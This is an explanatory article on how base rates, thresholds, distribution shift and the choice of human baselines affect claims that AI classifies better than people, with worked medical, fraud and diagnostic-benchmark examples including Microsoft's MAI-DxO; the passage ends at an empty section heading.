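# Testing claims that AI outperforms humans at classification when the benchmark differs from real use

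## What it means to say that AI beats humans at classification

Classification means sorting cases into categories. Radiologists classify when they decide whether a mammogram shows cancer, as do benefits officers when they decide whether a claim is fraudulent and military analysts when they decide whether a vehicle in an aerial photograph is a tank. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the same work. Most learn from past cases with known answers and then give each new case a score. Their developers and the hospitals, agencies and armed forces that use them often say that they classify better than people.

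A comparative claim is that an AI system classifies specified cases better than specified people do, by a specified measure. Such claims usually rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. Deployment is the use of the system on real cases, where its output affects what someone does. The more a benchmark resembles deployment, the more informative its scores are about how the system will perform there. Judging that resemblance requires knowing exactly what the claim compared.

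### The parts of a comparative claim

Suppose a company announces that "our system detects the disease more accurately than specialists". This invented sentence leaves six things open.

A claim that AI beats humans must first specify which system it is about, including its threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. In diagnosis, a lower threshold catches more of the sick but raises more false alarms among the healthy, so the same system can perform very differently depending on where the threshold is set. A developer who sets it after seeing the test results can choose the one that happened to do best. For *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people on what studies of diagnostic AI should report. Under the resulting checklist, researchers should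 give reasons for their thresholds and separate those they set in advance from those they explored afterwards. According to *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of clinical AI evaluation, diagnostic papers frequently leave out how the threshold was selected and where the data came from.

The word "specialists" is just as vague. The human baseline, the measured human performance the system is compared with, could come from four consultants at one teaching hospital or from sixty doctors of mixed experience. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, plus their field of expertise if the report calls them experts. Some baselines don't require experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a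 study of general abilities, but a hospital would learn little from a comparison with it on reading scans.

The choice of cases also matters. Consecutive patients from a clinic make a different test from a convenience sample, and it is easier to tell advanced disease from perfect health than early disease from the conditions that resemble it. The checklist therefore includes the severity of disease in patients who have it and the other diagnoses in those who don't.

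The information available to each side also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. This makes the comparison fair, but those conditions may never occur in practice. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), points out that doctors in laboratory reading studies often see only the images, while doctors at work often have the patient's history, other test results and other scans. Beating radiologists who lack this information therefore doesn't show that a system would beat radiologists working in a hospital.

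The fifth part is the measure, which has its own section below. The last is the reference standard, the procedure used to determine the right answer. It might be a biopsy, two years of follow-up or the vote of an expert panel. With a panel, a specialist who disagrees with the vote is marked wrong even when the specialist is right. And if panel members saw the system's output before voting, their answers may lean towards it.

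With these gaps filled, the company might say that version 3 of the system had higher sensitivity than twelve radiologists at the same specificity, on 2,000 consecutive scans from four hospitals. It would also specify that the system's threshold was set before the test, that the system and the radiologists had only the scan, and that the reference standard was biopsy or two years of follow-up. Someone could check this claim, which is much narrower than the announcement.

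### Measures of performance

Measures of yes-or-no classification start from four counts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports these counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The counts come from data on 894 women, with a probability threshold of 10%.

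| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, those that belong to the class sought, that the classifier flags (here 414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are positive (434 of 894, or 49%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive (414 of 578, or 72%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are negative (296 of 316, or 94%). Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right (710 of 894, or 79%).

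Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a system is right given the true answer, which nobody has when the system produces its output. A surgeon looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, the probability that the patient has the disease given the flag, which depends on the base rate. Petrick and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity stay the same if two sets of cases differ only in the proportion with the disease. Real settings rarely differ only in that proportion. Patients at a cancer centre have usually had earlier tests and tend to have different symptoms from patients at a family doctor's, so sensitivity and specificity can change too.

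The word "accurately" suggests accuracy as the measure, which counts every error as equally bad. Surgeons who judged the same 894 women with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each would have an accuracy of 85%, compared with the model's 79%. But they would miss about 65 cancers where the model misses 20, while raising about 95 fewer false alarms. The 10% threshold reflects a judgement that operating properly on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as unnecessary advanced surgery does harm. By that judgement, the 45 additional missed cancers are as bad as 405 unnecessary operations, far more than the 95 or so avoided, so the model does better. Because the winner depends on the measure, readers need the four counts, but they often do not get them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, covers many tests whose published figures were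 too sparse to reconstruct the table.

All of these figures are for a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91. A specialist who answers only yes or no has a single point on this graph, so there is no curve to compare with the model's.

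The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman could then reach the 10% threshold and surgeons following the model would never choose advanced surgery. Checking calibration would reveal this problem. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% turn out to be positive. ADNEX ranked the women well but was poorly calibrated on this group, in which 23% more tumours were malignant than the model's probabilities implied. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, sensitivity rose and accuracy fell, so anyone judging by accuracy would have preferred the uncorrected model. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*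 (2025), lists the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure that weighs the costs of errors and a plot of the predicted probabilities as essential to report, but does not include accuracy.

### How use can differ from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a system and those it processes in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint probability distribution of X and Y, where X is the input, such as the pixels of a scan or the details of a payment, and Y is the true answer. This definition covers several kinds of shift.

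In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. In label shift, the base rate changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Two other differences are not from statistics textbooks. Under adversarial conditions, someone alters cases or behaviour to make the classifier err. The people in the comparison may also work differently on the job than they did in the test. The examples below are invented, except the one about fever.

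| Difference from the test | Medicine | Fraud | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs (covariate shift) | A hospital installs a new make of scanner | A bank takes on customers in a country it never served | A system built on desert images meets snow |
| Different base rate (label shift) | A test from a cancer clinic moves to general screening | A system tested on suspicious claims now sorts all claims | Half the test images show tanks; on patrol, one vehicle in a thousand is a tank |
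| Changed relation between input and answer (concept shift) | In a pandemic, fever no longer points to bacterial sepsis as it did | New rules make a once-forbidden type of claim lawful | An army begins to mount guns on civilian pickup trucks |
| An opponent | A clinic edits records to obtain a higher payment | Thieves split a transfer into small sums | Crews hide vehicles under netting and set out decoys |
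| Different human working conditions | Doctors in the test lack the earlier scans they use at work | Investigators in the test cannot telephone the claimant | Analysts in the test see one still image and no live video |

The fever example comes from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model that warned staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had changed what a fever indicated, and the model was raising false alerts.

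Label shift is the easiest kind to repair. Someone who knows the new base rate can adjust the system's probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. It is not always clear which kind of shift has occurred. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a single change can meet the definitions of both covariate and label shift unless one specifies what stays fixed, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. It helps to know what causes what. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) notes that a disease causes its symptoms, whereas a borrower's behaviour determines whether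 the borrower counts as good or bad. An outbreak of a familiar disease can thus raise the number of patients without changing the disease's symptoms, which is label shift.

An opponent poses a different problem because they change the inputs in response to the system. Average benchmark performance is a poor guide when someone is searching for inputs the system gets wrong and sending more of them. In milder cases, people change the inputs without deceit. Finlayson and colleagues mention that hospitals recorded more sepsis diagnoses once sepsis was reimbursed at a different rate.

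Any of these differences can eliminate AI's advantage over humans. A change in base rate alone can reverse which of two classifiers makes fewer errors, and medical AI's advantage over clinicians has disappeared in tests outside the systems' home region.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting the system's output decide some or all cases without a full human judgement of each. An organisation that uses a classifier can delegate anywhere from none to all of its cases, and the claim that has to be true depends on how much it delegates.

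In the most cautious use, the system gives a second opinion and a person still judges every case. The test should then compare how well people do with and without the system. Testing the system alone cannot show this, as *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* explains; researchers need a reader study, in which doctors interpret cases with and without the software. A system can help people even if it is less accurate than they are, as long as it catches what they tend to miss. But even an excellent system can do harm if people rely on it and stop looking for themselves. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists whose sensitivity fell because they relied too heavily on mammography software. In the 2026 paper *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that AI evaluation in general should measure teams of people and AI systems.

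A system can also sort the queue so that people see the most urgent or suspicious cases first. The US rule on radiology software of this type (Federal Register, 2020) keeps ordinary care as the default for all cases. The text on FindLaw adds that the software does not remove cases from the queue and that its maker must show effective triage, for example a shorter time to review. This requires good ranking, for which AUC is a natural measure, but the time saved also depends on how many patients arrive and how many radiologists are on duty. Sorting is safe only while someone reaches the end of the queue. If a fraud office can investigate only 500 of 10,000 claims, the sorting in effect decides which 9,500 go uninvestigated.

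Letting software clear easy cases alone is a limited form of open delegation. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained European certification for software that closes breast screening cases without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The permission covers only exams that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The claim to test is how many cancers are among the cleared cases, and how many of those radiologists would have found. Overall accuracy is almost useless for testing this. Vara puts the share of normal screening mammograms at about 97%, so a program that cleared every exam would be right about 97% of the time and miss every cancer.

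When a system decides alone, both its missed cases and its false alarms take effect, in unusual cases as well as routine ones. Vara names IDx-DR, which diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes, as the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging. To justify delegating this much, a claim that AI beats humans has to cover the full range of cases in deployment and weigh missed cases against false alarms. It also has to compare the system with the whole process it would replace. European screening programmes have two readers for every mammogram, so a system that outperforms the average radiologist working alone may still do worse than the pair.

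## What base rates and changed data do to a comparison

Researchers often put far more positive cases into a test set than occur in practice, because a test with only a handful of them would measure sensitivity poorly. This choice can determine whether the AI or people have the higher accuracy. In an invented example, an AI system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, while people have 85% and 97% on the same cases. If half of the test cases are positive, the AI has an accuracy of 92.5% and the people 91%. If only one case in a hundred is positive, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the people's accuracy is almost seven percentage points higher than the AI's.

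### What a flag is worth

Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A randomly chosen case is a true positive with probability π × Se, since it has to be positive and the classifier has to flag it. It is a false alarm with probability (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the first of these as a share of the two together:

PPV = π × Se / [π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)]

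This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. Dividing the true positives by the false alarms gives a version in odds, which is easier to use:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence that a case is positive. It is 9.5 for the AI (95% divided by 10%) and 28.3 for the people (85% divided by 3%). At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and neither ratio is large enough to make a flagged case more likely positive than negative. Among 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive, the AI would flag 95 positives and 990 negatives, while the people would flag 85 positives and 297 negatives.

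| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 95 | 85 |
| True cases missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 990 | 297 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy | 90.1% | 96.9% |

The AI's flags were less reliable than the humans' on the half-and-half test set too, where 90.5% of the AI's flags were correct, compared with 96.6% of the humans'. The difference looked small because half the cases were positive, so almost any flag was probably right.

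The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that they do for a fixed classifier under label shift, where the base rate changes but the inputs within each class look as they did before. The classifier's output depends only on the input, so it flags the same share of each class. The proof doesn't cover people, whose answers also depend on what else they have seen. People miss rare targets more often, for example, so the human sensitivity of 85% may be too high for a 1% base rate.

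In computer security, base rates can be much lower than 1%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If a detector flags all 20 of those records and only one in 100,000 harmless ones, about a third of its alarms are false. Lowering its sensitivity to a more realistic 70% reduces the share of alarms that are correct only from 66% to 58%. Keeping perfect sensitivity but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces that share to about 2%.

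Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a detector more than missed intrusions do, because a security officer who keeps finding nothing will start to ignore it. Several of the systems whose published results he examined had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his hypothetical network, though a few came close to what it needed. He acknowledged that he had assumed the base rate rather than measured it. His argument shows that an alarm is weak evidence of an intrusion when intrusions are this rare. It does not show that people would do better, since nobody can read a million records a day.

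### Where the ranking flips

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate:

accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp

Accuracy is then 0.90 + 0.05π for the AI and 0.97 − 0.12π for the people, where π is the base rate. The two are equal when 0.17π = 0.07, which gives a base rate of 41.2%. The AI makes fewer errors above that rate, and the people make fewer below it. The AI therefore does better on a test set split evenly between positive and negative cases. The people would do better in breast screening, where cancer is rare and the base rate is far below 41.2%.

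But accuracy ignores what each kind of error costs. At the 1% base rate, choosing the AI over the people means finding 10 more true cases and raising 693 more false alarms. The AI is therefore preferable only if a miss costs more than 69.3 times as much as a false alarm. The general formula for the break-even ratio is

[(1 − π) / π] × (difference in false alarm rate / difference in sensitivity)

which here is 99 × 0.07 / 0.10. Whether 69.3 is a demanding figure depends on the use. Many people would accept 70 unnecessary second scans to find one more cancer. Far fewer would accept stopping the benefits of 70 honest families to catch one more fraud.

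The comparison should also include flagging nobody and flagging everybody, which take no skill. At this base rate, flagging nobody is 99% accurate, which is better than either the AI or the people. Compared with flagging nobody, the people find 85 cases but raise 297 false alarms, or 3.5 for each case found. Compared with the AI, flagging everybody finds the last 5 cases but adds 8,910 false alarms, or 1,782 for each additional case. The table below repeats these calculations for three base rates. Each entry gives the range of harm ratios (the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm) for which that option is best.

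| Base rate | Flag nobody | Use the people | Use the AI | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 18 | above 18 |
| 10% | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 6.3 | 6.3 to 162 | above 162 |
| 1% | below 3.5 | 3.5 to 69.3 | 69.3 to 1,782 | above 1,782 |

Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag everybody when the base rate is 50%, use the AI when it is 10%, and use the human classifiers when it is 1%.

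### Net benefit

Doctors may find it hard to say how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but they can often say how probable a disease would have to be before they treated it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way of comparing models that uses this threshold probability, and Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the reasoning behind it. Let P be the gain from treating someone who has the disease and L the loss from treating someone who doesn't. Treating a patient with probability p of disease is worthwhile if p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L. The two sides are equal at the threshold probability pt = L / (L + P), so the odds pt / (1 − pt) equal L / P.

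Net benefit subtracts the false positives from the true positives after weighting them by those odds:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × pt / (1 − pt)

Here n is the number of cases. At the 10% threshold from the ovarian tumour model, one true positive offsets nine false ones. In the invented example with a 1% base rate, the people then have a net benefit of 85 − 297/9, or 52 true positives, per 10,000 cases. The AI has 95 − 990/9, or −15, which is worse than flagging nobody (0). A classifier improves on flagging nobody only if its predictive value is higher than the threshold probability, and the AI's is 8.8%. For a doctor who would treat at a probability of 1%, the AI has the higher net benefit, 85 compared with 82. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of threshold probabilities, so readers who weigh false positives and missed cases differently can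 each find the result at their own threshold.

Rousson and Zumbrunn also show that choosing a threshold without considering the consequences of errors can limit a test's usefulness. They used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A common method picks the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which for their model was a predicted probability of 0.306. The resulting test was useful for doctors whose own threshold probability was near that figure. For doctors whose thresholds were further away, its net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

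Researchers can still estimate the net benefit in real use from a test set with too many positive cases. They take the sensitivity and specificity from the test set and the base rate from another source, trying several values if nobody knows the true one. This works if the cases within each class resemble those in deployment. A developer whose test set is half positive cases therefore has little excuse for reporting only the accuracy on it.

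### Moving the threshold

Developers can reasonably answer the reversal by pointing out that the AI's 95% and 90% belong to one threshold, and that its users can choose another. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the invented system has a specificity of 97%, the same as the people, and a sensitivity of 88%. It then finds more positives than they do with no more false alarms, so it is better at every base rate and for every cost ratio. Among the 10,000 cases, it would find 88 positives and the people would find 85, and each would raise 297 false alarms.

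The people's performance is a single point on the ROC graph, at a false alarm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 85%. If the AI's curve passes above that point, some threshold beats the people whatever the base rate is. A change in base rate can therefore make a claim about the AI at a fixed threshold false, but not the claim that its curve passes above the human point. A developer who answers a base-rate objection this way has to know where the curve runs near that point, which can't be determined from a high AUC alone. If the hypothetical AI found only 80% of true cases at a 3% false alarm rate, none of its thresholds would match the people for some combinations of base rate and the weight given to misses and false alarms.

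Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* extends the idea to any number of classifiers. They draw the convex hull, the outer boundary of all the points and curves on the ROC graph, and show that a hybrid that switches between the classifiers on the hull performs at least as well as the best single classifier under any conditions. The four options in the last table are the corners of such a hull. On a smooth curve, Rousson and Zumbrunn choose the point where the slope equals [(1 − π) / π] × [pt / (1 − pt)]. With equal costs, the slope is 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%, so the lower base rate calls for a far stricter threshold.

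If the system produces probabilities, its users can correct them directly by multiplying the probability of each class by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1 (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*). For a system trained on half-and-half data and moved to a base rate of 1%, this divides the odds by 99. A score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 16%. The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't change the curve. With two classes, it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 50% to 99%.

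Saerens and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

That result used the true base rate, which users often don't know. They can estimate it from the share of cases that the system flags, because that share equals π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp). Solving for the base rate gives

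π = [share flagged − (1 − Sp)] / [Se − (1 − Sp)]

The invented AI flags 10.85% of cases at its original threshold, and (0.1085 − 0.10) / 0.85 gives 1%, the true base rate. Lipton and colleagues developed the method for any number of classes and listed its requirements: the cases within each class must look the same as before, every class in the new data must also occur in the old, and the system's outputs must distinguish the classes. The estimates can be rough. In the experiment by Saerens and colleagues, the true base rate was 10%, but this method gave an estimate of 18.1%, and another that refines its estimate in repeated steps gave 14.7%. Correcting with the second estimate still gave an accuracy of 93.6%, close to the result with the true base rate.

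A failure of the first requirement is more serious. Suppose a hospital uses a different scanner, which lowers the invented AI's specificity to 85% while the base rate stays at 1%. The system now flags 15.8% of cases, and the formula gives an estimated base rate of 6.8%. Staff who had set the threshold for 1% would relax it, even though false alarms had become more frequent. They would need cases from the new scanner with known answers to discover the mistake.

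### What moves the curve

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the system has become worse at telling the classes apart. One common reason is a spectrum effect, where a test's performance changes because the mix of milder, more severe or more confusing cases is different. Many diseases vary in severity, and tests make most of their errors on borderline patients.

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease that people have if some quantity, such as blood glucose, is above a cut-off, and a test that measures the quantity with some error. When they lowered the population average, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who had it were only just above the cut-off. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose. With 20% of people ill, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of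 95%. They then simulated two well-separated groups, as in a study that recruits sick patients in a hospital and healthy people elsewhere. With the same 20% ill, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a test for a bacterial infection that about 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A study in the general population reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower the chance to 50%. If the doctor uses the first study's figures in Bayes' theorem, the result will be wrong even with the right base rate, because that study's sensitivity and specificity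 don't apply to these patients.

Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in 8 of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. They attribute the link to factors such as the mix of patients. The lack of a significant link in the other 15 meta-analyses doesn't prove that performance was stable.

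Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, so a spectrum effect can shrink the AI's lead or enlarge it. Suppose the invented AI finds 99% of advanced tumours and 75% of early ones, while the people find 86% and 80%. If five out of six tumours in the test are advanced, the overall sensitivities are the original 95% and 85%. If only one in five is advanced, as might happen in screening, the AI finds 79.8% of tumours and the people find 81.2%. The people still raise fewer false alarms, so they now do better on both measures. A stricter threshold would lower the AI's sensitivity further, and a looser one would add false alarms. The developer's reply no longer works because the AI's curve is now below the human point.

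Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against relying on ROC curves at new base rates because a class can contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, as the early and advanced tumours do. They also warned against it when attributes help to cause the class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, answered that these concerns apply mainly to one of two types of domain, and that the curve should hold for some real problems of the other type.

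The direction of cause helps to tell them apart, as it does in recognising label shift. The curve is more likely to hold for a disease than for loan defaults, since a rise in defaults probably means that the borrowers have changed. Even for a disease, the curve may not hold if the mix of subclasses changes, as the mix of pneumonias does in an outbreak of viral pneumonia. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a correction that estimates new proportions for both classes and subclasses, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. A developer who relies on the curve should therefore give a reason to expect the same mix within each class.

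Concept shift can do more damage. If new rules make a once-forbidden type of benefit claim lawful, a fraud detection system will keep giving those claims high scores until it is retrained. Suppose they all score higher than the median fraudulent claim. To avoid flagging them, the benefits office would have to raise the threshold so far that the system missed more than half of the fraud. Investigators who have read the new rules can stop flagging these claims and still look for the rest of the fraud. But if the developer retrains the system and nobody tells the investigators about the new rules, the system may have the advantage.

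### How much worse the AI can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when its data change. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a function that gives the right answer for each input. The source domain S supplies the data for building the system, and the target domain T is where it will work. Let h be the classifier, H the class of possible classifiers it comes from (for instance, every setting of a particular neural network), and ε the probability of an error. Then

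εT(h) ≤ εS(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the error in the source domain. If the benchmark represents that domain, the invented AI's error there is 7.5%.

The second term contains the divergence d, which is based on how often two classifiers in H disagree with each other. For each pair, the rate of disagreement in the source may differ from the rate in the target, and d is twice the largest such difference across all pairs. Differences between the domains that would never affect a classifier in H therefore don't count. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the right answers, so researchers can estimate d from unlabelled cases. In practice they train another classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and the better it does, the larger the divergence.

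The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. A severe concept shift would make λ large, meaning that no classifier in H works well on both the source and the target. Measuring λ requires labelled cases from the target, and a developer with plenty of those could measure the AI's error there directly.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities proves the bound.

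Using it is harder. Estimating d from m unlabelled cases in each domain adds a further term:

4 × √{[2v × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m}

v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With a VC dimension of 1,000, 100,000 cases from each domain and a δ of 5%, this term alone is about 2. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound would be useless. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence is hard to compute because it involves searching for the largest gap, and that the bound is practical only if each input has one definite answer. A richer class H can also reduce λ while increasing d, an example of the trade-off that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) emphasises.

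Even if every term were known, the bound alone would not settle a comparison with people, because it has no term for their error. People don't belong to H, and they may struggle with changes that d leaves out. Suppose ½ d is 3 percentage points and λ is 2. The invented AI's error in deployment is then at most 12.5%, but it could be anywhere below that. If people's error is still 9% in deployment, as it was on the benchmark, either side might be ahead. If the new cases are difficult for people and their error has risen to 15%, the AI certainly makes fewer errors. The bound also covers only total error, so when true cases are rare, the AI could miss many of them even if the bound is low.

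The comparison in deployment depends on two changes:

AI's lead in deployment = its lead on the benchmark + rise in human error − rise in AI error

In the invented example, the AI leads people by 1.5 points on the benchmark. Suppose the AI's error rises by 4 points on new data. If people's error rises by 1 point, they lead by 1.5 points, and if it rises by 6, the AI's lead grows to 3.5. Researchers can't tell how much people's error rises by testing only the AI, so they have to give people the same new cases.

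## How human performance is measured in AI comparisons

Even when people are tested on the same cases as the AI, their score depends on who they are, what they may consult, how hard they try and how often the cases contain what they are looking for. In 2025, for example, Microsoft described its diagnostic system as four times as accurate as doctors. In 2026 the claim was "more than twice as accurate". The system hadn't become worse, but the new comparison was with doctors who could look things up.

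### Microsoft's two baselines

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft AI turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into a test of step-by-step diagnosis. The journal chooses these cases because they are difficult and instructive. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. If a participant orders a test that the article doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because in pilot runs the reply "not available" had shown participants that they were pursuing the wrong line of inquiry.

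This is classification with a very large number of categories, since the answer could be almost any disease. Another language model, the judge, grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the published diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the others' work. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, with visits and tests costing about $2,400 per case. A version that ran several of these panels in parallel and used another panel to choose the final answer reached 85.5% at about $7,200. The human doctors averaged 20% at just under $3,000.

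The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone, by text chat. The researchers barred search engines, language models and all other online medical sources because the original articles are online, and a doctor with a search engine could have found the answer. But the rule also took away the reference works that doctors use when a case puzzles them. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to finish as many cases as they could. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

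A family doctor would usually refer one of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, call it unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison. The question is more pressing for the 85.5% figure because it pools the work of several simulated panels, while the doctors each worked alone. The best of the 21 doctors scored 41%, twice the average, so even among generalists the result depended heavily on who took part.

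Two other features of the test might have biased the comparison but probably had little effect. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the headline AI scores cover all 304. But the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so using the same cases for both would not have narrowed the gap. The judge ran on o3, which also powered MAI-DxO, and might have given higher scores to answers phrased in its own style. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from people, they disagreed with the judge on five and thought it too strict on four of those.

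*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) uses the phrase "more than twice as accurate", which matches the comparison with physicians who had references (83/36 = 2.3). The ratio for physicians without references is 3.8, close to the original figure of four.

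| Comparison | AI | Physicians | Ratio | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no references | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 60 |
| 2026, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 |

Access to references therefore accounts for almost all of the change in the headline. The physicians were again primary care doctors and general internists working individually, according to a Ukrainian article on the study (Sizov, 2026), and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not include specialist teams. A hospital still has no figure for how well its own diagnostic process performs to compare with the system's results.

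The last row of the table comes from more typical emergency department cases that Microsoft added to the benchmark. The AI's score barely changed, while the physicians did much better than on the journal's difficult cases. Choosing hard cases had therefore enlarged the AI's lead. It also meant that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 2025 study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one.

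### Real emergency patients

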